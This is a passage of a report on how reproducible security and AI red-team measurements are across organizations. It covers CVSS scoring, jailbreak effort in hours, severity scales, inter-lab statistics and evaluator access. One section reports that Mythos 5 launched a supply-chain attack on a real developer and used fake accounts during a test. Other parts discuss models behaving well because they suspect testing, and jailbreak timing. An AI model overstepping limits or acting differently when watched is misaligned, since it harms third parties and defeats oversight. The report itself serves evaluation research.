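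Some of these differences are legitimate, since a company that ships software with an extra protection switched on can reasonably score a flaw lower than the NVD does. Others are harder to defend. Microsoft's own scores differed within 75 of 159 groups of flaws that shared the same description, type of weakness and affected product. Standard wording may hide real differences between those flaws, but outsiders can't tell from the description. Zhang and colleagues also found that consistency has improved since 2025.

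Organizations that use different scales agree even less. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compared CVSS with three other rating systems and found almost no agreement beyond chance. Some disagreement is expected because the systems measure different things. One, for example, estimates how likely it is that someone will exploit a flaw. A "high" rating on one scale therefore can't substitute for a "high" rating on another.

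The NVD finds where scorers differ by comparing an organization's component values with its own and giving a reason for each mismatch. In NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for VulDB as of 06/28/2022* (2022), the vulnerability database VulDB matched the NVD on 57.5% of the values. One mismatch repeated the Acrobat dispute: VulDB had answered "network" for a flaw in how a program reads a file, where the NVD had answered "local". The reason given for such a mismatch can settle a whole class of later cases. However, a high match rate shows only agreement with the NVD, which may itself be wrong. It may help to replace a question that keeps causing trouble. According to the Eclipse Foundation, CVSS 4.0 did this with scope.

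### Adding up an attacker's effort

Under the Common Criteria, a laboratory attacks a product such as a smartcard or a router and rates what each successful attack required. The rating, called attack potential, is the sum of points for five factors. The official table of points is in the Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022).

Suppose an expert spends three weeks breaking into an office router, using specialized equipment, brief access to the device and design documents that the maker shares only with partners. The expert then publishes a program that carries out the attack, and a beginner learns to use it in two days.

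| Factor | Maximum points | The expert's attack | The beginner's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 19 | Up to a month: 4 | Up to a week: 1 |
| Expertise | 8 | Expert: 6 | Layman: 0 |
| Knowledge of the product | 11 | Restricted: 3 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 10 | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | 9 | Specialized: 4 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | | 18 | 2 |

A total of 14 to 19 means the attack requires a "moderate" attacker, while anything below 10 is within reach of a "basic" one. The two columns differ only in what the public knows about the router. A small difference in time can also change the rating. If the expert had needed five weeks, the time would have scored 7 points instead of 4, and the total of 21 would have put the attack in the "high" band.

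Point totals are only comparable within one version of the table. For smartcards, laboratories score finding an attack and carrying it out separately, then add the two. According to GlobalPlatform (2026), they can give up to 6 points for the time spent finding the attack and 10 for the time spent carrying it out, compared with up to 19 for time in the general table.

Under the scheme, evaluators also don't have to test for attacks beyond the level that the certificate covers, according to the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022). A certificate therefore supports the claim that the laboratory found no workable attack up to a stated level of effort, but it doesn't establish how much effort it would take to break the product.

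A national certification body checks the laboratory's work and issues the certificate, and the other countries in a recognition agreement accept it. The worldwide agreement generally covers only the two lowest of seven assurance levels, which require a product to resist no more than a basic attacker. It covers higher levels when countries have agreed on detailed requirements for one type of product. European countries accept each other's smartcard certificates at much higher levels. Smartcard laboratories also share a rating guide with example attacks, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, publishes a version of it. Countries have apparently needed a good deal of shared, product-specific detail to accept each other's results from demanding tests.

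The methodology sets no standard price or duration, and both depend on the product and the level. A certification can take long enough for its evidence to become outdated. The Swedish body asks for a new search of public vulnerability databases if 30 days or more have passed between the last search and the final report. iTeh Standards' *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022), a European standard, instead fixes the testing time in advance, which makes the cost easier to predict.

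### Hours to break an AI model

The UK AI Security Institute measures effort by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team, defines this as a reusable method for getting harmful, accurate information out of a model across the many exchanges a real project would take. Davies contrasts it with a single toxic reply. This definition sets a minimum severity, which makes the hours more meaningful.

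The institute's team has broken every leading model it tested, but some now take longer to break. Davies reported a rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours between models released about six months apart. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the difference in expert effort at 40-fold. The time also depends on the type of request. Breaking safeguards took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported in May 2026 that the team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot.

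The drop from 7 hours in 2025 to 6 hours in 2026 is not good evidence that safeguards got slightly worse. The tests covered different models and may have covered different kinds of misuse. Even if they had been alike, a single time for each model would be weak evidence. If an expert is equally likely to succeed in any minute of work, and two equally hard models are each broken once, the chance that one takes at least r times as long as the other is 2/(1 + r). The times would differ by a factor of at least 2 in two thirds of such comparisons, and by a factor of at least 40 in about 5%. The assumption is crude, but it suggests that the 40-fold gap is probably real and that a gap of an hour or two is not evidence of a real difference.

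Hours also depend on who does the work. The ten professionals who attacked the university network differed widely in how much they found, and there is little reason to expect jailbreakers to be more alike. A team that broke a company's previous model may break the next one in minutes by reusing its method. The weakness would be real, but a team without that method might need days to find it. The Common Criteria partly address this by giving points for knowledge. AI testers could instead report both the time taken to find a jailbreak and the time taken to apply it to a new request.

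Expert hours also leave out computing. In another test that The Star describes, the institute's team used an algorithm to send a model thousands of automated prompts. An expert might spend ten minutes starting such a program and then leave it running all night, so the record should give the amount of computing used as well as the expert's working time.

The rule for when to stop testing can change the result even if everything else stays the same. Suppose five experts attack a model. Three succeed after 3, 5 and 9 hours, and two give up after 20. The successful attempts took 5.7 hours on average, but three of the five experts had not succeeded before hour 9, and the last two would have needed more than 20 hours. A laboratory that stopped all five after 6 hours would have recorded two successes averaging 4 hours, making the model look easier to break. Testers should therefore also report the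 unsuccessful attempts and the time limit.

### Severity scales for AI

The simplest AI scales derive severity from the kind of harm. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a platform that sorts findings into 15 categories and combines the category with an automated judge's score between 0 and 1. A leaked password is critical if the score is at least 0.9, high from 0.7, medium from 0.5 and low from 0.3. Two organizations with the same judge would give the same label. But the platform rates a leaked system prompt as critical even though the prompt may contain nothing sensitive. A small error in the judge's score, such as 0.89 instead of 0.91, can also change the label. People can correct the labels by hand, but two organizations may correct them differently.

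For agents, it makes more sense to rate what the agent did. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) proposes seven levels, based on whether the action was reversible, whether it affected another party, and whether it gave the agent or attacker more privileges. These are mostly questions of fact that a second organization could answer from the logs. A panel of three language models agreed closely with a fixed set of rules, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and about 0 is no better than chance. But the models also made some of the same errors, which high agreement can't reveal. In particular, they failed to recognize chains of actions that escalate step by step.

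The best evidence on human raters comes from *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of Google's protocol for AI agents that make payments. The study used AIVSS, an OWASP scale that adds ten factors about AI agents to the components of CVSS 4.0. Eight people from universities and industry practiced on two examples, then each rated 15 of 25 possible threats by choosing the component values. The researchers calculated the severity bands from those values.

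Pairs of raters put a threat in the same band 92% of the time. The raters also matched an earlier rater's band in 111 of 120 cases. Alpha was 0.80, but its interval was wide (0.52 to 0.98), partly because there were only 25 threats. Raters can also agree often by chance when most cases fall in one band. If 90% of threats were medium and two people assigned bands at random in that proportion, they would agree 82% of the time.

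These results are much better than those of Wunder and colleagues, but the two studies aren't directly comparable. Wunder's team looked for disputed components, while Aviv and colleagues told raters which system design to assume and measured agreement on whole bands, where disagreements about components can cancel out or make no difference. Their study shows that a small group with the same facts and some practice can agree on broad bands, but not that two red teams would agree on findings from their own tests, where each team also decides which facts to write down.

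### Which rating travels better

Severity ratings are easier to reproduce across organizations than measurements of effort, because a finding leaves a record that people at different organizations can rate independently. An expert who has already broken a model can't repeat the search without remembering the answer, and a second expert's time reflects that person's skill as well as the model's defenses. However, hours can be counted without deciding how bad a harm is. A very large difference in hours is probably more trustworthy than a difference of one severity band.

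To calibrate severity ratings, two organizations could each rate the same 30 past findings before a test and compare the answers component by component. They would then write a rule to settle each disagreement, such as one over whether an agent's email counts as reversible if the recipient hasn't opened it. During the test, a second person should independently rate a sample of the findings. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), for example, clinicians rated harmful advice on a World Health Organization scale that runs from no harm to death, and a second clinician rated 114 of the items. Each rater should also rate some old findings again after a few months, because Wunder's participants often changed their minds.

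It is hardest to check whether organizations rate the most serious findings alike, because nobody should circulate working instructions for a nerve agent just to compare ratings. Organizations would have to calibrate on less dangerous examples or have a few cleared experts rate the real ones together. They should also publish the number of findings at each level instead of an average. Level 6 isn't six times as bad as level 1, so an average could let many offensive jokes outweigh one set of instructions for making a weapon.

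To compare effort across organizations, teams need to measure it against a common reference model. Suppose one team typically takes 2 hours to break the reference model and 10 hours to break a product, while a slower team takes 4 hours and 20 hours respectively. Their raw times for the product differ by a factor of two, but both teams find it five times as hard to break as the reference model. For this ratio to be informative, each team would need several experts, and the reference model would need to be replaced once its weaknesses became known. The ratio could still be misleading if one team knew the reference model's type of defense especially well.

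Once both ratings are calibrated, testers can report them together by giving the effort it took to reach each level of severity. For the second chatbot described at the start, that might be one minute for a rude joke and 30 expert hours for the nerve-agent instructions.

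## Having a second organization repeat the test

Clear procedures, validated judges and calibrated severity ratings make it more likely that two organizations will get the same result. To find out whether they do, a second organization has to run the test. The inter-laboratory trials mentioned earlier do this for physical measurements, such as the amount of lead in drinking water. An international standard, ISO 5725, sets out how to run these trials and analyze the disagreements.

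### How measurement laboratories analyze disagreement

A trial commonly involves 8 to 15 laboratories, each of which measures the same material more than once by the same written method. ISO 5725 treats every result as a sum:

result = overall average + this laboratory's deviation + random error

Random error makes one laboratory's repeated measurements of the same water differ slightly. The laboratory also has a deviation that is the same in every measurement, which may come from an instrument that reads a little high. Averaging more measurements reduces the random error but not the deviation.

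Statisticians describe each kind of error by its variance, which is the square of its standard deviation. The two variances add up:

reproducibility variance = within-laboratory variance + between-laboratory variance

In 95% of cases, two results from one laboratory should differ by less than 2.8 times the within-laboratory standard deviation. For results from two different laboratories, the limit is 2.8 times the reproducibility standard deviation, which is the square root of the sum above.

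An AI red team can't detect the bias in its results by repeating its own test, because the bias comes from its judge, its attackers' skill and its interpretation of the success criterion, which stay the same each time.

### An invented example with three teams

Suppose three teams follow the same written procedure, and each tries 400 goals on model A and 400 on model B. These figures are invented:

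| Team | Success rate on A | Success rate on B | Difference (B − A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8% | 12% | 4 points |
| Second | 20% | 26% | 6 points |
| Third | 14% | 18% | 4 points |

If the goals are independent and A's true rate is about 14%, chance alone gives a team's figure for A a standard deviation of √(0.14 × 0.86 / 400), or 1.7 percentage points. The three figures for A have a standard deviation of 6 points, so their variance is 36. Chance accounts for only 3 of that, and differences between the teams account for the rest, which is more than 90%. By the rule above, a team that repeated its own test on A should usually get within about 5 points of its first result, while two different teams could differ by as much as 17.

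A reader could not detect this from the teams' error margins. The first team would report 8%, give or take 2.7 points, and the second would report 20%, give or take 3.9. Both margins correctly allow for chance, but the ranges don't overlap even though both teams tested the same model.

Suppose the second team had tested only A and the first team only B. A buyer would see 20% for A and 12% for B, and would choose B. Yet every team that tested both models found B worse, by 4, 6 and 4 points. The difference between a team's two figures isn't affected by anything that raised or lowered both equally.

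The average difference is 4.7 points, with a margin for chance of about 2.9, so the three teams together have good evidence that B is worse. The first team alone would have found a difference of 4 points with a margin of 4.1, so it couldn't have ruled out that the models were equally safe.

Each team should therefore test both systems. If cost or access prevents this, each team can test one system and a shared reference model. Suppose the first team gets 12% for B and 10% for the reference, while the second gets 20% for A and 23% for the reference. B is 2 points above the reference and A is 3 points below it, so B is again worse, by 5 points. But this estimate combines four uncertain rates instead of two. With 400 goals per rate, the margin of error is about 7 points, and the teams would need roughly four times as many goals to halve it.

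Subtraction doesn't remove every kind of deviation. If one team's judge misses half the successes, it also halves the difference between the models, so the teams should compare ratios as well. The problem is more serious when a team's methods favor one model, as the attackers' instructions did in the simulations by Feffer and colleagues. A team that tests both models with one set of instructions won't notice this, but several teams with different instructions might. If the three teams in the example had found differences of 4, −6 and 11 points, the buyer would have learned that the ranking depended on who ran the test.

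Three teams can reveal a problem but are too few to measure its size. If the teams' deviations follow a bell curve, an observed standard deviation of 6 points among three results is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 3 to 38 points. This is one reason trials of laboratory methods use more participants.

### Joint exercises by government institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has run three joint exercises that resemble a laboratory trial. In the first, in November 2024, the US, UK and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, on whether it made up facts about material it was given, and on its abilities in several languages. The network reported that both small differences in method and the techniques used to optimize the model could affect the results. For example, an institute that compresses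 a model to run it more cheaply is testing a slightly different model.

Singapore led the second exercise in early 2025, and the network describes it in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. Participants tested two models with downloadable weights, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages, including English, French, Korean, Kiswahili and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. A language model and people both judged the responses.

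The strength of the models' safeguards and the reliability of the automated judge both varied by language. The network concluded that future tests need translations that fit the local culture, more thorough testing of the judge's instructions and clearer guidelines for human annotators. A literal translation can turn a harmful request into one that makes little sense locally, and a refusal is then weak evidence of how well the model's safeguards work.

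Such an exercise can't easily separate the effect of the language from the effect of the annotators. If the Korean annotators count more responses as harmful than the French annotators do, the model may be less safe in Korean or the Korean annotators may be stricter. An organizer could check by having all the annotators also label the same few hundred responses in English. These responses would serve the same purpose as the reference model in the invented example.

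The third exercise dealt with agents. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* dates it to July 2025 and lists its subjects as leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. Singapore led the work on leaks and fraud, and the UK led on cybersecurity. The participants ran tasks from public benchmarks on open-weight and closed models, and concentrated on problems with the methods rather than on the models' scores.

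All three exercises were meant to improve testing methods, so they show where institutes' results can differ but don't measure the variance between teams, which a buyer would need. The UK and US institutes have also published joint assessments of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese model Kimi K3. These combine the two institutes' work instead of having the second institute repeat the first one's test and publish its own figure.

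### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's models, and they published the findings that August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards around its own models to make the tests possible.

OpenAI found that the Claude models followed a developer's instructions well when a user's instructions conflicted with them, but were less resistant to jailbreaks than o3 and o4-mini. On a test of how often models make up facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's reasoning models refused far less often but gave more wrong answers. Anthropic found o3 at least as well behaved overall as its own models, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than Claude to help with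 harmful requests.

Both companies largely followed the rule from the invented example by running the same tests on their own models and the other's. But a developer may have spent months using a test to improve its own models, and it also knows best how to run them. OpenAI acknowledged that differences in access and familiarity made an exact comparison hard to do fairly. These differences could favor a developer's own models, and subtracting one model's score from another's doesn't remove that advantage.

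The most credible findings are those that favored the other company, such as Anthropic's findings on OpenAI's o3, because a developer's tests are probably not biased toward a competitor's models. They could be if the developer had designed them to expose weaknesses it had already found in its own models.

Neither company repeated the other's tests, so the exercise provides little evidence about reproducibility. If Anthropic had also run OpenAI's jailbreak test on the same models, readers could have seen whether the Claude models still did worse when their own developer ran it. The companies could do this in a future exercise by exchanging their prompts, judges and instructions.

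### Two accounts of one incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks. Each model had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute gave the models access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters to see what they could do.

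Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 failed to solve one of these challenges by permitted means, then tried a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that the target is expected to install. The software belonged to a real developer unconnected to the test. Mythos 5 submitted the code through the software-sharing site GitHub and created fake accounts to press for its approval, but the attack failed.

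The size of the incident depends on what is counted. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute found 19 actions outside the permitted scope in 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in 9 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs.

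Anthropic published that assessment on October 23, the same day as UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Both organizations used simulated reruns because repeating the original test would have meant letting a model attack real people again.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the institute's full account. The researchers started just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. During long tasks, software periodically replaces a model's history with a summary so the model can keep working. The researchers edited this summary to add up to 16 pieces of evidence that the developer was a real person and that the model was on the real internet. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while another program made up realistic responses to its actions. They also asked the model directly whether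 attacking would cause harm.

In a second experiment, they put eight models through 100 invented scenarios that offered a similar temptation. Anthropic also ran controlled reproductions of the original run. The table gives Anthropic's figures as reported in Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026).

| | UK AI Security Institute | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
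| How often Mythos 5 attacked | It tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs of the invented scenarios | It started the attack in 83% of reproductions |
| Warnings before the attack | Not part of the edited-summary experiment | Notes about harm to real people, added to its earlier reasoning, cut this to 13% |
| Warnings once it was committed to the attack | It continued in every sample despite 16 pieces of evidence, and in 3 of 25 despite a section that also told it not to attack | It stopped in 2% of runs without extra information and in 5% with it |
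| Newer Anthropic models | Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in 0.3% of runs and Opus 5.5 in none | Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and an internal model started attacks in 0% to 13% of runs |

The 60% and the 83% don't conflict, because they measure different things in different situations. The figures on warnings also differ, and together they suggest that the timing of a warning matters a great deal, which neither 13% nor 100% would show alone. Anthropic's notes prevented most attacks when it added them before the attack began. The institute added its evidence when Mythos 5 already had the code ready to submit, and that prevented no attacks. When Anthropic warned the model after the attack had started, it got nearly the same result as the institute.

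An explicit instruction was much more effective than evidence in the institute's experiment. Given the instruction, Mythos 5 stopped in 22 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true share of runs in which it would attack anyway could be from about 4% to 30%.

The starting point also changed the results within the institute's own work. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in the invented scenarios, and Mythos 5.1 almost never did, but both often continued the attack when the researchers started them from the summary of Mythos 5's work. Because the model starts with another model's plan, this second design tests whether it will continue an attack rather than start one. A second organization that used only one of these designs could reach the opposite conclusion about GPT-5.5.

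Both organizations found that Mythos 5 behaved worst and that newer Anthropic models did much better. XenoSpectrum points out that they disagree on the reason. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed. Järviniemi and colleagues can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they suspected that their behavior was being tested. Mythos 5 expressed that suspicion in only 2% of its runs in the invented scenarios, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. Another laboratory could rerun either experiment perfectly and still not settle the question, because the newer models would probably recognize the test again. To settle it, the laboratory would need scenarios that those models don't recognize as tests.

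The agreement between the two accounts is also weaker evidence than it would be if the organizations had worked independently. They studied the same transcripts, shared their findings and discussed them as they worked. The institute ran its simulations with a version of Petri, a testing tool that Anthropic released, and used Anthropic's Opus 5 to run the scenarios. If that setup made some attacks look unrealistically easy, both organizations could have missed it. The institute is sharing the transcripts with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, for an independent review.

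### The record a second team needs

The institute and Anthropic could discuss anything that was unclear, but most second teams will have only what the first team wrote down. One published standard for such records is STREAM, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed in 2025 after consulting 23 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. It covers benchmarks that measure whether a model could help someone develop chemical or biological weapons. Its criteria concern how the test relates to a threat, how it was built and scored, how the testers tried to draw out the model's full ability, how the model performed, what baselines it was compared with, and how the results were interpreted.

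STREAM helps the reader of a company's report judge how much an evaluation proves. It would tell a second team how many questions there were and how the testers graded the answers, but a team needs more than that to repeat an attack. A minimum record for red teaming would contain:

- *The claim and the margin.* This is the completed test plan, along with how close a second result must be to count as the same. Finding no significant difference is not enough, because a small test can easily miss a large one. To show that two rates near 10% agree within 2 points, each team needs about 1,700 goals, even if their results turn out identical.
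- *The target.* The record should give the version and all the settings discussed earlier, and the dates of the first and last attempts.
- *The goals and prompts.* The second team needs the full text, including any follow-up questions. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked models whether an attack would cause harm, six of seven models often attacked despite saying that it would. When they asked only whether the developer was real, they found clear evidence of such a contradiction in three.
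- *The attackers.* This covers their instructions, experience and tools, the attack budget, and the rule for stopping. Opus 4.8 often ran out of room for text in the institute's scenarios, and the researchers think it might have attacked more often in longer runs.
- *The environment.* For agents, the team should save the simulated websites and files, the program that generates responses, and any obstacles. Mythos 5 usually gave up on an attack because of practical barriers, such as being unable to create an account. A second team whose simulation made accounts easy to create would probably record more attacks.
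- *The judge.* The record should include its exact instructions, version and cutoff, with the human labels used to measure its errors on each system.
- *Every attempt.* The team should keep one entry for each attempt, with the goal, the full exchange, the verdict and any technical fault, such as the server errors in Erdem's experiment.
- *The reference result.* The same team should run the same test on a model that others can also obtain.
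- *Changes to the plan.* If the team dropped a goal or replaced a judge halfway through, it should say when and why.

The attackers, the environment and the reference result are furthest from what STREAM was designed to cover. They also take the most work to document, especially when people attack by hand. A team can at least record the attackers' screens and have them note why they changed approach.

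Before publishing, the team should give the record to a colleague who took no part in the test and have that person repeat a small part of it without asking questions. Anything the colleague wants to ask about is missing from the record. Finding a gap this way takes far less work than finding it after a second organization has spent weeks on a repeat.

### What a second team cannot repeat

A second organization can't repeat a test if the model is no longer available, even with a complete record. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. That makes a later test possible, but an outside team still needs access. If the weights are downloadable, the first team can keep a copy and publish a hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. For a hosted model, the team should ask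 the developer to keep the tested version available for a fixed period, such as six months.

If that fails, a second team can still have its own judge score the saved responses. This checks the scoring but not the attacks. The first team can also test the old model and its replacement side by side before the provider retires the old one. A later team can then test the replacement and use it as the reference model. Providers also retire the models used as automated attackers and judges, so the same precautions apply to them. Downloadable models are safer for these roles where they perform well enough.

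A developer that learns of a flaw should fix it, even though this prevents an exact repeat of the test. If the same message later fails, the repair may have worked, the second team may have set something up differently, or the original success may have been rare. Suppose the message originally worked in 30 of 100 attempts and now fails 20 times in a row. At the old rate, that would happen less than 0.1% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the message originally worked in only 5 of 100 attempts, 20 failures in a row would happen 36% of the time. The team would need 59 failures in a row to bring that probability below 5%.

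The second team should also check its setup by sending an attack that is known to still work. If that fails too, the setup is probably wrong. It is better for a second team to confirm the flaw before the repair, or for the developer to keep an isolated copy of the unrepaired system. After the repair, the team should try variations of the attack, since a filter may block little more than the original wording.

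When prompts are secret, as Gray Swan's and MLCommons's are, the owner can let a second team run them on a secure computer without taking copies. The owner can also publish a hash of the list before testing, so an auditor can confirm later that nobody changed the prompts after seeing the results. Even with both measures, the public cannot judge whether the prompts are good.

For less dangerous subjects, the owner could randomly split the prompts and publish half. If a system fails on 11% of the public half and 12% of the secret half, outsiders can reproduce the first figure and have some reason to trust the second. This works only until developers train on the public half, so the owner would have to compare the two rates again for each new model. A second team could also write its own prompts from the same specification. If its results match the first team's, the finding is stronger because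 it doesn't depend on one list of prompts. Any difference may come from the prompts rather than the system.

Live conditions are the hardest to recreate. The UK institute no longer gives models open internet access by default in these tests, so later repeats have to rely on simulations, and some models notice the simulation. In 89% of its runs in the invented scenarios, GPT-6 Astra stated that the results of its actions were fabricated, so Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of their reruns of the incident. A second team should report how often a model voices such suspicions and run a few harmless tasks in both the simulation and a real, closed network to see whether the model behaves the same way.

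## Who oversees the test, what access testers get and who sees the results

A second organization can repeat a test only if someone gives it access to the model and to the first team's record of the test. Financial regulators can order a test of a bank, influence what it covers, read the report and tell other firms what went wrong. As of December 2026, no single body does all of this for AI. The EU can compel testing, but developers still largely decide what outside testers may examine and how much of the evidence the public can read.

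### What the law requires

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardized, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to document that testing. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. The duty has applied since August 2025. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

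A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but the Act still applies to it. Signatories agree to have independent outsiders evaluate each model unless it is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already gone through the process, or they have searched properly and found nobody suitable. Evaluators need relevant expertise, good security and a commitment to protect confidential information, but they don't need a license.

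The code also requires evaluations to be reproducible, but it doesn't specify the attacks, the number of attempts or the judge. Two signatories could comply and still publish success rates that nobody can compare. The Commission's AI Office receives a fuller report on each model than the public does, so it is well placed to find out how much the methods differ. Unlike the authorities that oversee threat-led tests under EU financial law, it doesn't routinely approve the scope of a test beforehand.

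US state laws concentrate on disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and how far outside evaluators took part, but doesn't require them to hire any. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can and keep the full text for five years. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large AI developers. Placing the office there could make it easier to borrow methods from finance.

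The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would require developers to join a testing program run by the Department of Energy before releasing an advanced model. A single government program could use the same method for every developer, which would make results easier to compare than a general duty to test would.

Anthropic's own draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026, is less demanding. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic promised to rewrite a passage that would have overridden some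 state laws.

### Whether evaluators should need a license

The best argument for licensing is that an evaluator who depends on a developer for access has a reason to avoid offending it. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that METR is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, and that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. A licensing body could set rules on such ties, and the threat of losing a license would give evaluators a reason to be strict with their clients.

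Licensing also has drawbacks. Few organizations can do this work, and strict entry rules could leave developers with even fewer to choose from. Malta's financial regulator heard the same concern about threat-led testing. Large consultancies could handle the paperwork more easily than universities or small nonprofits, which produce much of the research on new attacks. A government could also use its licensing power to silence an evaluator that criticized it or a favored company. It isn't clear what a licensing exam should cover while the methods are still changing.

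Licensing AI evaluators would probably do more to make them independent than to make their results comparable. Accredited penetration testers still sold very different services under the same name, and licensed AI evaluators could do the same unless the license required a common test. One compromise would be to require a license only for evaluations that count toward a legal duty. Anyone could still test models and publish the results without one.

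### Working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only a nearly finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing misses some of the worst risks. A model can cause harm while only the company's staff are using it. The danger also depends on the company's monitoring and controls, which nobody can assess from the model alone.

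Evaluators also had less freedom to publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts at the time, which let testers use their own methods but required written approval before publishing. The outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the contract were confidential. Anthropic had similar power over METR's review of one part of its August 2026 risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could have vetoed publication altogether, though it removed nothing.

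In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees would get much the same access as its own risk-assessment staff, with company laptops, desks and internal tools. It compared them to the resident examiners that regulators place in the largest banks. A month later OpenAI announced its own program with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares three of these arrangements. The terms for METR at Anthropic come from *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Those for Apollo come mainly from *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and those for Transluce from *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (Transluce).

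| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behavior |
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Internal tools; staff may share information as they would with colleagues | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; approved staff | A few models, including at least one internal one; selected tests and transcripts |
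| What the company can remove | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not a finding just because it is unfavorable | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
| What the evaluator can say about removals | Whether it thinks they were justified | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they significantly affected its conclusions |

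METR's work at OpenAI covers the company's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study how models work internally, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, so Mowshowitz likens its role to contract work.

OpenAI's program is narrower than both Anthropic's and the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. In MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has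 to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

Wide access doesn't guarantee a report that outsiders can check. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one it had announced three weeks earlier. To avoid helping other developers, it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe the important gaps.

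A UK House of Commons committee asked about the redactions. On December 4, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused to give it the full report or the missing information, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Anthropic could have blocked the whole of METR's earlier review but removed nothing from it, probably because that review relied only on Anthropic's own risk report. Evaluators with deeper access learn more secrets, so they may have more evidence that they can't publish.

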